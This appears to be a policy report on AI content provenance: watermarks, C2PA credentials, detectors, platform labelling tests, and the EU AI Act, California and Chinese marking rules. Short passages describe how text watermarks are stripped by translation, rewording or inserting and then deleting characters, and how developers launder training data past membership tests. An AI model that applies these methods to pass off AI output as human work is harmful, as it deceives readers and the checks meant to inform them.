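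For closed models, researchers have developed membership tests, which rely on a model's tendency to respond differently to text it has seen, for example by predicting the next word with unusual confidence. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) explains that a developer can defeat these tests by rewriting an article before training. The model may then memorise the rewritten version, and a test with the original finds little. The article's author can't know whether this happened or what the new text looks like. An author can also plant a hidden pattern in her work beforehand, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

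*idSCD* (2026) proposes a test for whole datasets, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside author doesn't have. The paper warns that its results are statistical evidence, not proof, especially in court. Such tests may be more useful to an auditor who has the developer's permission to access the model, or to a court that orders access.

### The EU's summary of training content

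The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used, describe data they licensed, collected from users or generated with other models, and explain how they handled opt-outs. For text and images scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

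The training-data summary required by the EU AI Act is the only one of these records that a developer of a closed model must publish. It would have helped with Books3, because a provider that trained on The Pile would have to name it, and anyone could then look up its sources. The summary has the same weakness as the company standards, which is that the provider writes it and outsiders cannot check it against the data. The Commission can ask questions, but under the Act it is not expected to check individual works.

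If a picture agency with a large website published the photographer's pictures, the agency's domain may be on the list, and she would have grounds to ask the provider or a court for more information. If the pictures were only on her own site, it would probably fall outside the top 10% even if the crawler had copied every picture on it.

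## How much content is marked and who can check it

Companies measure the uptake of provenance tools by counting the organisations that have signed up, the products that can mark a file, the files that carry a mark, and the marked files that reach viewers with a label. They rarely publish the last of these figures, but someone who sees the picture of the flooded railway station on a social network benefits only if a label reaches her.

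### Organisations that have signed up

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe started, reports 6,000 members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. C2PA is a separate body with 48 paying members. Neither number shows how many members sign their files.

The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI output by the end of July 2026, and that about half were small and recent companies. The code has one section for companies that provide generative AI and another for organisations that use it, and signatories choose the sections that apply to them. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, counted 82 signatories of the section that includes a promise to build a detector. Companies that sell marking and detection tools may also sign that section, although the law puts no duty on them. The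 total therefore suggests interest among small firms, but we can't tell from it how many of them build provenance tools.

### Products that can mark a file

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 8% visibly labelled deepfakes.

For an earlier version of the survey, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), researchers asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and hidden watermarks, and read each product's documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 18 of the 50 systems. Ten relied on metadata, which anyone can remove, and only six used a hidden watermark. Eight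 put a visible mark on the picture, but half of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

Ten of the 11 companies that ran their own model marked their pictures, compared with eight of the other 39 systems. Some of the others were apps built on models from companies such as Stability AI that marked pictures in their own products, but the marks did not carry over to the apps. Small apps that sell AI pictures are the customers that independent builders of provenance tools would need, but in early 2025 most of them had not adopted any tool.

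The survey may have missed some marks, because the researchers found public detectors for only two hidden watermarks. It also came before the EU's marking rules took effect. OpenAI has since dealt with part of the problem by putting SynthID into pictures made through its API, so apps built on its image model now pass on a watermark even if their developers do nothing.

A device that can sign pictures may still leave most of them unsigned. In 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a Content Credential only to pictures edited with AI, so ordinary photographs had none, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were still debating how to introduce the feature. They were waiting for news publishers to adopt it, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

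### Files that carry a mark

Google reports the largest count by far. By October 2026 it had put SynthID into more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). In May the totals were 100 billion and 60,000 years, so nearly half of the images and videos were marked in less than five months, or roughly 570 million a day. The totals don't separate Google's output from its partners', so some of the growth may come from OpenAI, which adopted SynthID in May. They also don't show how many of these files were posted or how many marks survived.

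Nobody outside Google can check the count. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the terms of Google's public detector ban bulk checking by software. C2PA's checking code is open source, so anyone can check as many pictures as they like for Content Credentials.

IPTC, the news industry's standards body, checks every month how many news pictures carry a C2PA manifest. Its crawler, *Metawatch* (2026), visits a curated list of major news publishers and downloads the lead picture from up to 20 recent articles on each site, leaving out thumbnails and pictures further down the page. In July it found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026).

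Even that small number overstates how many signed pictures were on news sites, because four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. The other 11 were on news sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers, although a picture signed by Adobe's software may still contain an earlier manifest from a camera. The crawl found little sign of the press photographs that the system's founders wanted to protect.

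By November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 pictures, or about 40. With 20 pictures per site, two publishers switching on Content Credentials could account for the whole rise.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* lists several limits of its crawl. The November crawl reached 477 of the 554 sites on the list, and some publishers may send a crawler different pictures from the ones readers see. The crawler checks only the image file, so it would miss a manifest stored in an online repository. It also can't detect whether a publisher removed a manifest or never had one.

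Removal is a likely cause, because publishers lose ordinary metadata in the same way. In September, 89.3% of the pictures had no embedded metadata, compared with 80% in Imatag's 2018 study. IPTC checked lead pictures, which should, if anything, have had metadata more often than Imatag's wider sample. The problem is fixable, since Imatag found credit information on none of USA Today's pictures in 2019 and IPTC now finds it on 95%. But over IPTC's first four runs, 18 publishers went from some metadata to none, and only nine did the reverse.

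### Labels on social platforms

Indicator first tested the large social platforms in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram improved. The results are the latest published pass rates by platform, and IPTC (2026) analyzed what each platform missed.

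| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest have the same score but fail on different companies' files. Google and OpenAI use a C2PA manifest to record that a picture is AI-generated, while Meta uses ordinary photo metadata. According to IPTC, LinkedIn reads only the manifest and Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest reads both but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests. Google and OpenAI also follow different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform that handles one company's files may fail on the other's.

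IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both places. It has a stake in this advice because it maintains the standard for ordinary photo metadata, but the March results support the recommendation. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet its image generator did not appear to write Content Credentials, and Instagram did not appear to read them.

The test was easy because Indicator posted its own files and the companies had promised to mark and label them. Pictures that people have already cropped and reposted would probably be labeled less often. Platforms may also detect a mark without telling the viewer. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

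Even a correct label may not stay with a picture that leaves the platform. According to the marketing site Make Influence, most large platforms remove the manifest when they compress an upload, even those that have just used it to choose a label. A person who downloads such a picture and sends it to a friend passes on neither the label nor the manifest. Make Influence is a weak source, but its description fits what C2PA members say about uploads.

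Meta treats advertisements more strictly than ordinary posts. Since June 2026 it has scanned advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for AI content, including content made with other companies' tools, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. For ordinary posts, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram is making creators more responsible for labeling. This may increase the number of labels, but someone who wants to pass off a fake flood as real has no reason to add one.

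### Checking a suspect file

When the platform shows no label, the viewer has to check for herself. Suppose she has only a cropped screenshot of the flooded station, which ChatGPT generated. A C2PA checker will find nothing, because the screenshot has no manifest. Google's SynthID Detector, which covers OpenAI's pictures, may find the watermark, and so may OpenAI's own checking page. Google's Gemini chatbot will not, because it detects SynthID only in files from Google's own tools. If she checks only with Gemini, she could reasonably conclude that the picture has no SynthID watermark, when SynthID Detector might have found one.

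| Tool | What it can find | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA checkers | Manifests from any company that signs | No help once a platform or screenshot has removed the manifest |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple expected | Account needed, daily limits, no bulk checking by software |
| Gemini | Google's own SynthID marks, and some Content Credentials | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files a day |
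| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials | One image, audio file or PDF at a time, no video |

C2PA checkers are the only ones on this list that people can run on their own computers without limit, using an open-source program such as c2patool. Web-based C2PA checkers receive the whole file, as McCollum pointed out. Checkers also differ in which credentials they accept. Gemini accepts only Content Credentials in version 2.2 of the specification or later, and it may reject those from products that C2PA hasn't certified, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. It can't read manifests stored online, so the "durable" copies that C2PA offers for files whose manifests have been stripped don't help Gemini's users.

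Until October 2026, Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals with a corporate email address, so a freelancer who used a personal address would not have qualified. Now anyone can use the site after signing in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that, according to a Google representative, there is no other way to get access.

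The detector accepts 20 file formats and, for audio and video, shows which parts carry the mark. Rijo reports that Google deletes the file after returning the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. A positive result doesn't show whether AI made the file or only edited it. Google says that in very rare cases the detector may report a mark in a file that never had one.

Not every company that uses SynthID is listed as covered by its detector. Beebom (2026) named the voice company ElevenLabs among the firms adopting SynthID in May, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* does not list it among the partners whose files the detector covers.

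Google offers bulk detection to some companies through a service on its cloud. According to the marketing blog EasyInsights, the first partners are Shutterstock, Snap, Canva, Fox Sports and the editing-software maker Avid, and the service also looks for output from other companies' models. If that list is right, large media businesses can screen thousands of files, while a small newsroom has to upload them one by one.

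OpenAI lets more people automate their checks. Since July, developers have been able to send images and audio to its verification service from their own software, one file per request. Files can be up to 50 megabytes and audio up to 60 seconds long, according to OpenAI. When available, the service also returns which model made the file and when. OpenAI limits how many requests an organisation can make. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, provenance researchers and regulators can apply for higher limits on images, but companies screening for commercial fraud generally can't, according to OpenAI's *Content Provenance API*. Only approved users can use Google's and OpenAI's text detectors.

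Two more large companies opened detectors in the summer of 2026. Meta's looks for Content Seal, its own watermark, and TikTok's covers files from apps owned by its parent company, ByteDance. In July Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own AI pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported that test in a guide to the new detectors and also found that Google's tool had missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture.

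In August, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 large AI providers and ran 243 tests on their detectors. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that correctly identified every image from the company's own generator. Each detector only had to recognise its own company's output, which is easier than recognising AI images from any source.

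### Why "nothing found" proves nothing

According to OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks*, content that gets a negative result may still come from OpenAI's own models, because the marks may be missing or damaged. Google's detector has the same limitation, and Google advises users to gather more than one piece of evidence.

Google's help page for Gemini contradicts this advice, stating that a video or image without a detected SynthID mark "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". The same page later says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. A reader who stops at the first statement could wrongly conclude that a heavily edited image from Google AI was not made with it. Google told Lead Stories (2026) on 16 July that it had fixed the separate fault that made Gemini confuse results within a single chat.

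A negative result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 suspect pictures, half of them AI-generated, and uses a checker that never raises a false alarm. The strength of a negative result then depends on the share of AI pictures that the checker detects.

| AI pictures the checker detects | Pictures with nothing found | AI pictures among them |
|---|---|---|
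| 90% | 550 | 50 (9%) |
| 40% | 800 | 300 (38%) |
| 10% | 950 | 450 (47%) |

If the checker detects 90% of AI pictures, "nothing found" is useful evidence that a picture is real. If it detects 10%, that result is almost no evidence, because it lowers the chance that the picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 47%. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark or use software that removes it, so the bottom row is more realistic for deliberate fakes. The 2025 survey suggests that generators that add no mark were easy to find, at least before the law required marks.

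Some detectors look for statistical traces that AI generation leaves in a video instead of relying on marks. Nvidia introduced one for newsrooms in the summer of 2026. The EBU tried the demonstration version and had mixed results, so the detector doesn't yet make up for missing marks.

### Incumbents and independent builders on the same measures

Most independent builders publish far less about their uptake than Google does, and the figures they do publish measure different things.

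| Measure | Incumbents | Independent builders |
|---|---|---|
| Files marked or registered | 180 billion images and videos with SynthID | 67 million files registered with Numbers, of which 150,000 "fully verified" |
| Signed pictures in IPTC's July crawl | 11 of 15, signed by OpenAI, Adobe and Canva | 4 of 15, all IPTC's own |
| Labels on large platforms | 14% to 67% of test files | No published test |
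| Checks by users | More than 1 million SynthID checks a day | No published figure |

Google's count is about 2,700 times that of Numbers, a start-up that runs a blockchain registry. The comparison favours Google because its SynthID software automatically marks every picture from Google's generators, while Numbers users have to register each file. A registered file may also be a real photograph, which SynthID was not designed to mark.

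A gap in the right-hand column means that the builder has published no total, not that nobody uses the tool. ProofMode, SEAL and Starling Lab's signing add-on are free software that people run on their own devices, so their builders may not know the totals. Imatag and Digimarc sell marks to customers who may want to trace leaks and so have good reason not to reveal how many files they mark. Truepic reports figures for individual customers, such as OtterBox, but no overall total.

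Independent checkers have also struggled because too few files were marked. In 2025 Digimarc released a free browser extension that showed Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel tested it for two weeks and found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had credentials. The extension worked, but its usefulness depended on camera makers, publishers and platforms that Digimarc did not control.

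Truepic avoids this dependence because its customers receive each picture with its verification result, so the person who has to judge the picture nearly always learns about the mark. Google's checking tools receive about one request for every 570 files newly marked with SynthID, and some requests are for unmarked files. Platform labels also inform viewers who make no request, so the share of marked files whose viewers learn about the mark is higher than that ratio suggests. That share is still probably lower for SynthID than for Truepic, though Truepic marks far fewer files.

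## Why companies mark content: business interests and the law

Google adds SynthID to its users' pictures at no charge, and Adobe gives away the code for signing files with Content Credentials. Both companies can expect a return through the products they sell. OpenAI, by contrast, risked losing customers if it marked their text. It held back a working text watermark for about three years and released one only after the EU's marking rules had taken effect.

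### What each builder gains and loses

Adobe sells to newspapers and picture agencies, so it is awkward for the company that "photoshop" has become a verb for faking pictures. A signed edit history helps because a photographer can use it to show that she only cropped and brightened a picture. Adobe also sells Firefly, an image generator whose output carries Content Credentials, to businesses that worry about the legal status of AI pictures. A complete history has a drawback for Adobe, because it also shows AI edits that some customers would rather not mention.

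In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures on Facebook and Instagram. It relied partly on marks that editing software had written into the files, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after small touch-ups. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

Platforms also have reason to fear that labels reduce engagement. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Platforms earn money from what people view and share, so even a correct label can reduce their income. Wrong labels also bring complaints. The low labelling rates in Indicator's tests are consistent with this incentive, but reluctance can't explain all the failures, because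 IPTC traced many of them to platforms that read only one type of metadata.

Google gains most when other companies adopt its mark. Now that OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao embed SynthID, Google's detector is the only one that covers all their pictures, and each new partner makes it more useful. Google can also use the mark privately. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on AI output get worse, so developers want to keep such output out of their training data. Checking web pictures for SynthID would let Google discard pictures made by its own and its partners' models. Occasional errors would do little harm, because losing one real picture in a thousand hardly matters to a collection of billions, though the same error rate would be serious for a photographer accused of faking. The same check could help Google's search engine label or rank results.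 Google would benefit from these uses even if the public never checked a picture.

OpenAI gets a tested watermark without having to build one, but depends on a competitor for it. It also gains a selling point, telling business customers in its help page *EU AI Act* that its marks are easy to carry forward "without additional investment from customers".

Camera makers have weaker reasons to mark content than the other incumbents do. News agencies may pay extra for a camera that signs its photos, but most other buyers never need to prove that a picture is real. A maker that adds signing also risks a public failure, as happened to Nikon with the Z6 III.

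Independent vendors earn fees from certificates, watermarks, signing services and help with paperwork. Complicated rules benefit them, but free tools from Adobe, Meta or Google limit what they can charge.

Non-profits have no product to sell, so they depend on outside funding, sometimes from companies whose conduct they discuss. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) announced a $2 million fund with Microsoft to improve public understanding of AI. One recipient was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidance for companies on synthetic media and that also worked with OpenAI on a case study about marking text. Nothing suggests that the money changed the guidance, but a non-profit has a reason to soften its criticism of a funder. The alternative is to work with little money, as the volunteers of the Data Provenance Initiative do, and they struggle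 to keep their licence audits up to date.

### OpenAI's withheld text watermark

In the summer of 2023, as the Columbia Journalism Review recalled a year later, Google, OpenAI and other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to let users know when AI had generated something. By the time of that article, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had such a mechanism for ChatGPT's text but was not using it. According to the Journal's report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, staff had debated the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one. One person told the newspaper that it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

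Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the report's explanation for the delay. In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users the same month, and 69% thought such a tool would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

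The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reported that nearly 30% would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text, but left out the condition that a rival did not. With that condition, the survey suggests that each company can expect to lose users if it marks text alone, so none wants to go first, even though the public favours detection. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use another company's model. The survey is weak evidence of how many users OpenAI would have lost, since people often say they will use a product less and then don't, but it shows what information the company's managers had.

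After the Journal's report, OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It said its method was highly accurate and effective even against paraphrasing, but weak against wholesale rewriting, such as translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Finally, even a low false-positive rate would produce many mistakes across a large volume of text.

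These objections are serious, but they all still applied when OpenAI launched textGrain in October 2026. Rewording the text, for example, still defeats the mark. The obvious change since 2024 was the law, and OpenAI says it extended its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

OpenAI's launch is also consistent with worry about losing users. ChatGPT marks text by default only in the EU. According to Rijo, OpenAI said that a regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI has not said whether it will make marking the default worldwide (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Doubt about the technology would lead to the same caution, and the public evidence can't separate the two motives. Meanwhile, the situation described in the survey has reversed outside Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text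 everywhere, so a user in Canada who dislikes watermarks now has a reason to prefer ChatGPT.

### What Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 50(2), providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI output. According to the European Commission, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

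On 20 July 2026 the Commission published guidelines on what the marking duty covers. It does not cover source code, very short outputs, messages between machines, or intermediate files in closed industrial work, such as scenes in an unfinished film. Standard editing is also exempt. *Show your work* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, gives removing dust spots and correcting red eyes as examples. Replacing a face, summarising a text or imitating someone's voice goes beyond standard editing. An app would therefore have to mark a photograph of a dry railway station if it added a flood, but not if it only brightened the picture.

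The marking must also meet four standards, which DLA Piper explains from the guidelines:

- Effective marking lets people tell AI-generated content apart.
- Reliable marking works accurately across everything the system produces.
- Robust marking survives common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable marking can be read by other companies' systems.

No current tool fully meets the third standard, because none reliably withstands a deliberate attack. The Act takes cost and the state of the art into account, so a provider has to do what is technically achievable. It is unsettled what that means for text. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, notes that robust methods for text remain limited and that cost alone does not excuse a provider, though it may affect what is proportionate.

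The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. According to Cooley, that law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The guidelines were also late. The European Commission approved their content in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready and said they would apply only from then. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

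Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act uses the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model will usually be supervised by an authority in one of the 27 EU countries. Faegre Drinker expects strictness to depend at first on each authority's approach.

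### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content turns the four standards into specific steps. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, and signing it is voluntary. They published a first draft on 17 December 2025 (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2025). The final text appeared on 10 June 2026, after two drafts (Slaughter and May).

Providers who sign must mark their output with at least two machine-readable methods, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists two cases that need only one method: free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and systems sealed inside a physical product whose output never leaves it. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, though the threshold may fall as methods improve.

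Signatories must also preserve marks made by others. If someone uploads a signed press photograph and asks an AI tool to alter it, the tool must keep the photograph's existing metadata where feasible, and the provider's terms must forbid users from removing it. IPTC (2026) welcomes these rules and interprets the Code as encouraging publishers to put richer metadata into C2PA manifests. This interpretation suits IPTC's interests, since the organization writes metadata standards.

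The Code goes further than the Act on detection. Providers must offer a detector, normally free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for high-volume requests if their detector is expensive to run. According to Paul, Weiss, regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free and unrestricted access. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but each decides which organisations may use its text detector. Case-by-case approval is hard to reconcile with unrestricted access, and a newsroom that OpenAI refuses would have good grounds to object.

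By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's in turn. The Code suggests that checkers could pass a file to the right company's detector, marks could include a readable pointer to their owner, or companies could share one detector that none of them owns.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice makes dealing with the authorities easier. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that their marking is adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

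According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November, 103 of them as providers. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the list. Adobe's absence is surprising because it has promoted Content Credentials since 2019, but it doesn't show that Adobe breaks the law, since the Code is only one way to comply.

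### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers fewer companies and fewer kinds of content than the EU's rules. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer the public a free detector. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, and added duties for platforms and camera makers that start later.

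China moved first, when its Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible labels on AI content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that name the provider and give the item a number.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking by AI providers | From 2 August 2026; existing systems from 2 December 2026 | From 2 August 2026, above a million monthly users | From 1 September 2025 |
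| Text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duties on platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check metadata and label AI content |
| Duties on camera makers | None | From 2028, new devices must be able to sign what they record | None |

The row on platforms matters most to someone who sees a picture on a social network. The EU requires OpenAI to mark the picture of the flooded station, but lets the network remove the manifest on upload. California's rule addresses this loss, and platforms that change their software for California may do so everywhere. China's platforms must label a file even without a hidden mark if the user declares it to be AI-generated. If the platforms detect traces of AI generation, they must label the file as suspected AI content. This catches more fakes than a system that depends on marks, but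 it also risks mislabeling more genuine pictures.

### Whom the European law favours

Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon sells an app that creates pictures of furnished rooms for estate agents. If the app uses OpenAI's image model, each picture comes with a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark, the two layers specified in the Code, and OpenAI runs a detector for both. The company is still legally responsible for its app, but OpenAI has done most of the work, provided the company's software does not strip the marks. If the company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers, it has to find a watermark, a signing certificate and a detector itself. The law therefore gives small firms a reason to buy from the large providers, even where an open-weight model would be cheaper or better.

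Marking content is harder for open-weight developers. DLA Piper reports that the guidelines do not exempt open-source systems, though they only encourage makers of components, such as standalone models, to make compliance easier for others. Methods like SynthID-Text work in the software that picks each word, which someone running the model at home can leave out. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code suggested building marks into the model's weights during training, which would make them harder to remove. Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, questioned whether open-source models could feasibly carry marks. But in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, Maris thought the difficulty manageable as long as the duty applied only when someone places a model on the market. Mistral and the German company Black Forest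 Labs, which both release open-weight models, have signed the Code, so well-funded developers, at least, expect to be able to comply.

The same burden creates customers for independent vendors. Nearly all the unmarked image generators in the 2025 survey were apps whose companies had not built the model. Any of these apps that serves the EU must now mark its images. The French firms KeeeX and Label4ai and the American start-up Trufo, which all sell ways to mark or verify content, have signed the provider section of the Code. They presumably hope that app makers will look for suppliers among the signatories. The better-known vendors Truepic, Digimarc and Imatag have not signed.

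How much these vendors can earn is less certain. The company in Lyon could combine Adobe's signing code, a watermark from Meta or Microsoft and a certificate from SSL, all of which are free. Vendors would then have to charge mainly for putting the pieces together, running the detector and answering a regulator's questions. These services are useful, but modest compared with selling the technology itself.

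The duty to make detectors work together could help either large companies or independent builders. If companies agree to pass files between detectors, a small vendor's mark could be as easy to check as Google's, and an independent organisation could run the exchange. If they settle on one shared detector, SynthID has a long lead because many large generators already use it. Google would then have to give up some control, because under the Code a shared detector should be neutral between providers.

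The European rules place the heaviest burden on small developers who run their own models and the lightest on companies that supply a marked model to others. California avoids much of this problem by exempting systems with up to a million users, but people who want to make unmarked fakes can use those systems.

### Critics of compulsory marks

Critics of text watermarks mainly object that the marks catch the wrong people. Someone trying to deceive can avoid the mark by rewording the text or running an open model, while a student who used ChatGPT to tidy her English hands in a watermarked essay. In 2024 OpenAI raised a similar concern about people writing in a second language, though the company had a commercial reason to find fault with watermarks. The European rules partly address the objection by treating spelling and grammar correction as standard editing, which is exempt from marking,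 but they don't help someone who writes in Polish and has a model produce the English.

Text watermarks can currently lead to few accusations because few people can use the detectors. For the same reason, the public gets little from a mark that the law requires for its benefit. Opening the detectors, as the Code appears to require at least for journalists and researchers, would make the marks more useful but also increase the number of wrongful accusations. The case for compulsory marking is therefore weaker for text than for images, where detection survives ordinary handling better and a match is less likely to lead to a student losing her degree.

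WITNESS, the human rights organisation that helped build ProofMode, supports disclosure but objects to some forms of it. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that provenance tools should explain how a piece of media was made, not who made it. The EU's marking duty meets that test fairly well, since a SynthID or textGrain match identifies a company's model and not its user, and the duty does not apply to people who film real events. China's measures meet it less well, because a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks, but must then keep records, for at least six months, of who received it.

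From 2028, California's rule for camera makers will test the principle on genuine footage. New devices must offer signing and have it switched on by default, and the signed data must include the device's name and the time of recording. The law does not require the owner's name, and owners must be able to turn signing off. But the election observer who spoke to the World Privacy Forum feared this kind of data, which can link a video to a single phone. A person filming police violence would have to know about the setting and turn it off before recording to keep this data out of her video.

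## Whether competition produces better provenance tools

Laws in Europe and California require companies to mark AI output but leave them to choose the tools, so builders compete to supply them. In most markets, competition improves products in three steps:

- Rival makers publish tests that buyers can compare.
- Buyers, or regulators acting for them, see which product is better.
- Buyers switch to it.

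Provenance tools can fail at each step, for two reasons. A mark is more useful the more people can read it, so a weaker mark that every checker recognises may be better than a stronger one that few recognise. Most of the benefit also goes to people who don't pay for it, such as someone who sees the picture of the flooded station on a social network.

### Tests that buyers can compare

Google, OpenAI and Mistral have each described tests in which their own watermark came first or tied for first. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that the public benchmarks for text watermarks use different measures, text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates, so a buyer can't compare their results. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) reports that the benchmarks also leave out interoperability, although the EU's AI Act requires it.

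In November an outside team ran the same test on several text watermarks. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, set each detector to a false-positive rate of 1% and ran it on 12 collections of unmarked text with 1,000 different secret keys. They varied the key because the usual mathematical guarantee applies to the average over all possible keys, while a company picks one key and uses it on everything. Suppose 90% of keys never raise a false alarm and the other 10% wrongly flag one text in ten. The average is still 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys wrongly flags text ten times as often as it advertises.

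A key counted as bad if its real false-positive rate was above 1.5%. The table shows each watermark's results on the collection where it did worst, and the share of marked texts that the detectors found at about 1,000 tokens.

| Watermark | Bad keys | Marked texts found | Found with a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's green list | 14.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Aaronson's method | 14.7% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
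| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 5.1% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| textGrain, rebuilt from OpenAI's report | 4.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SynthID-Text, trained detector | 100% | 100% | Not possible |

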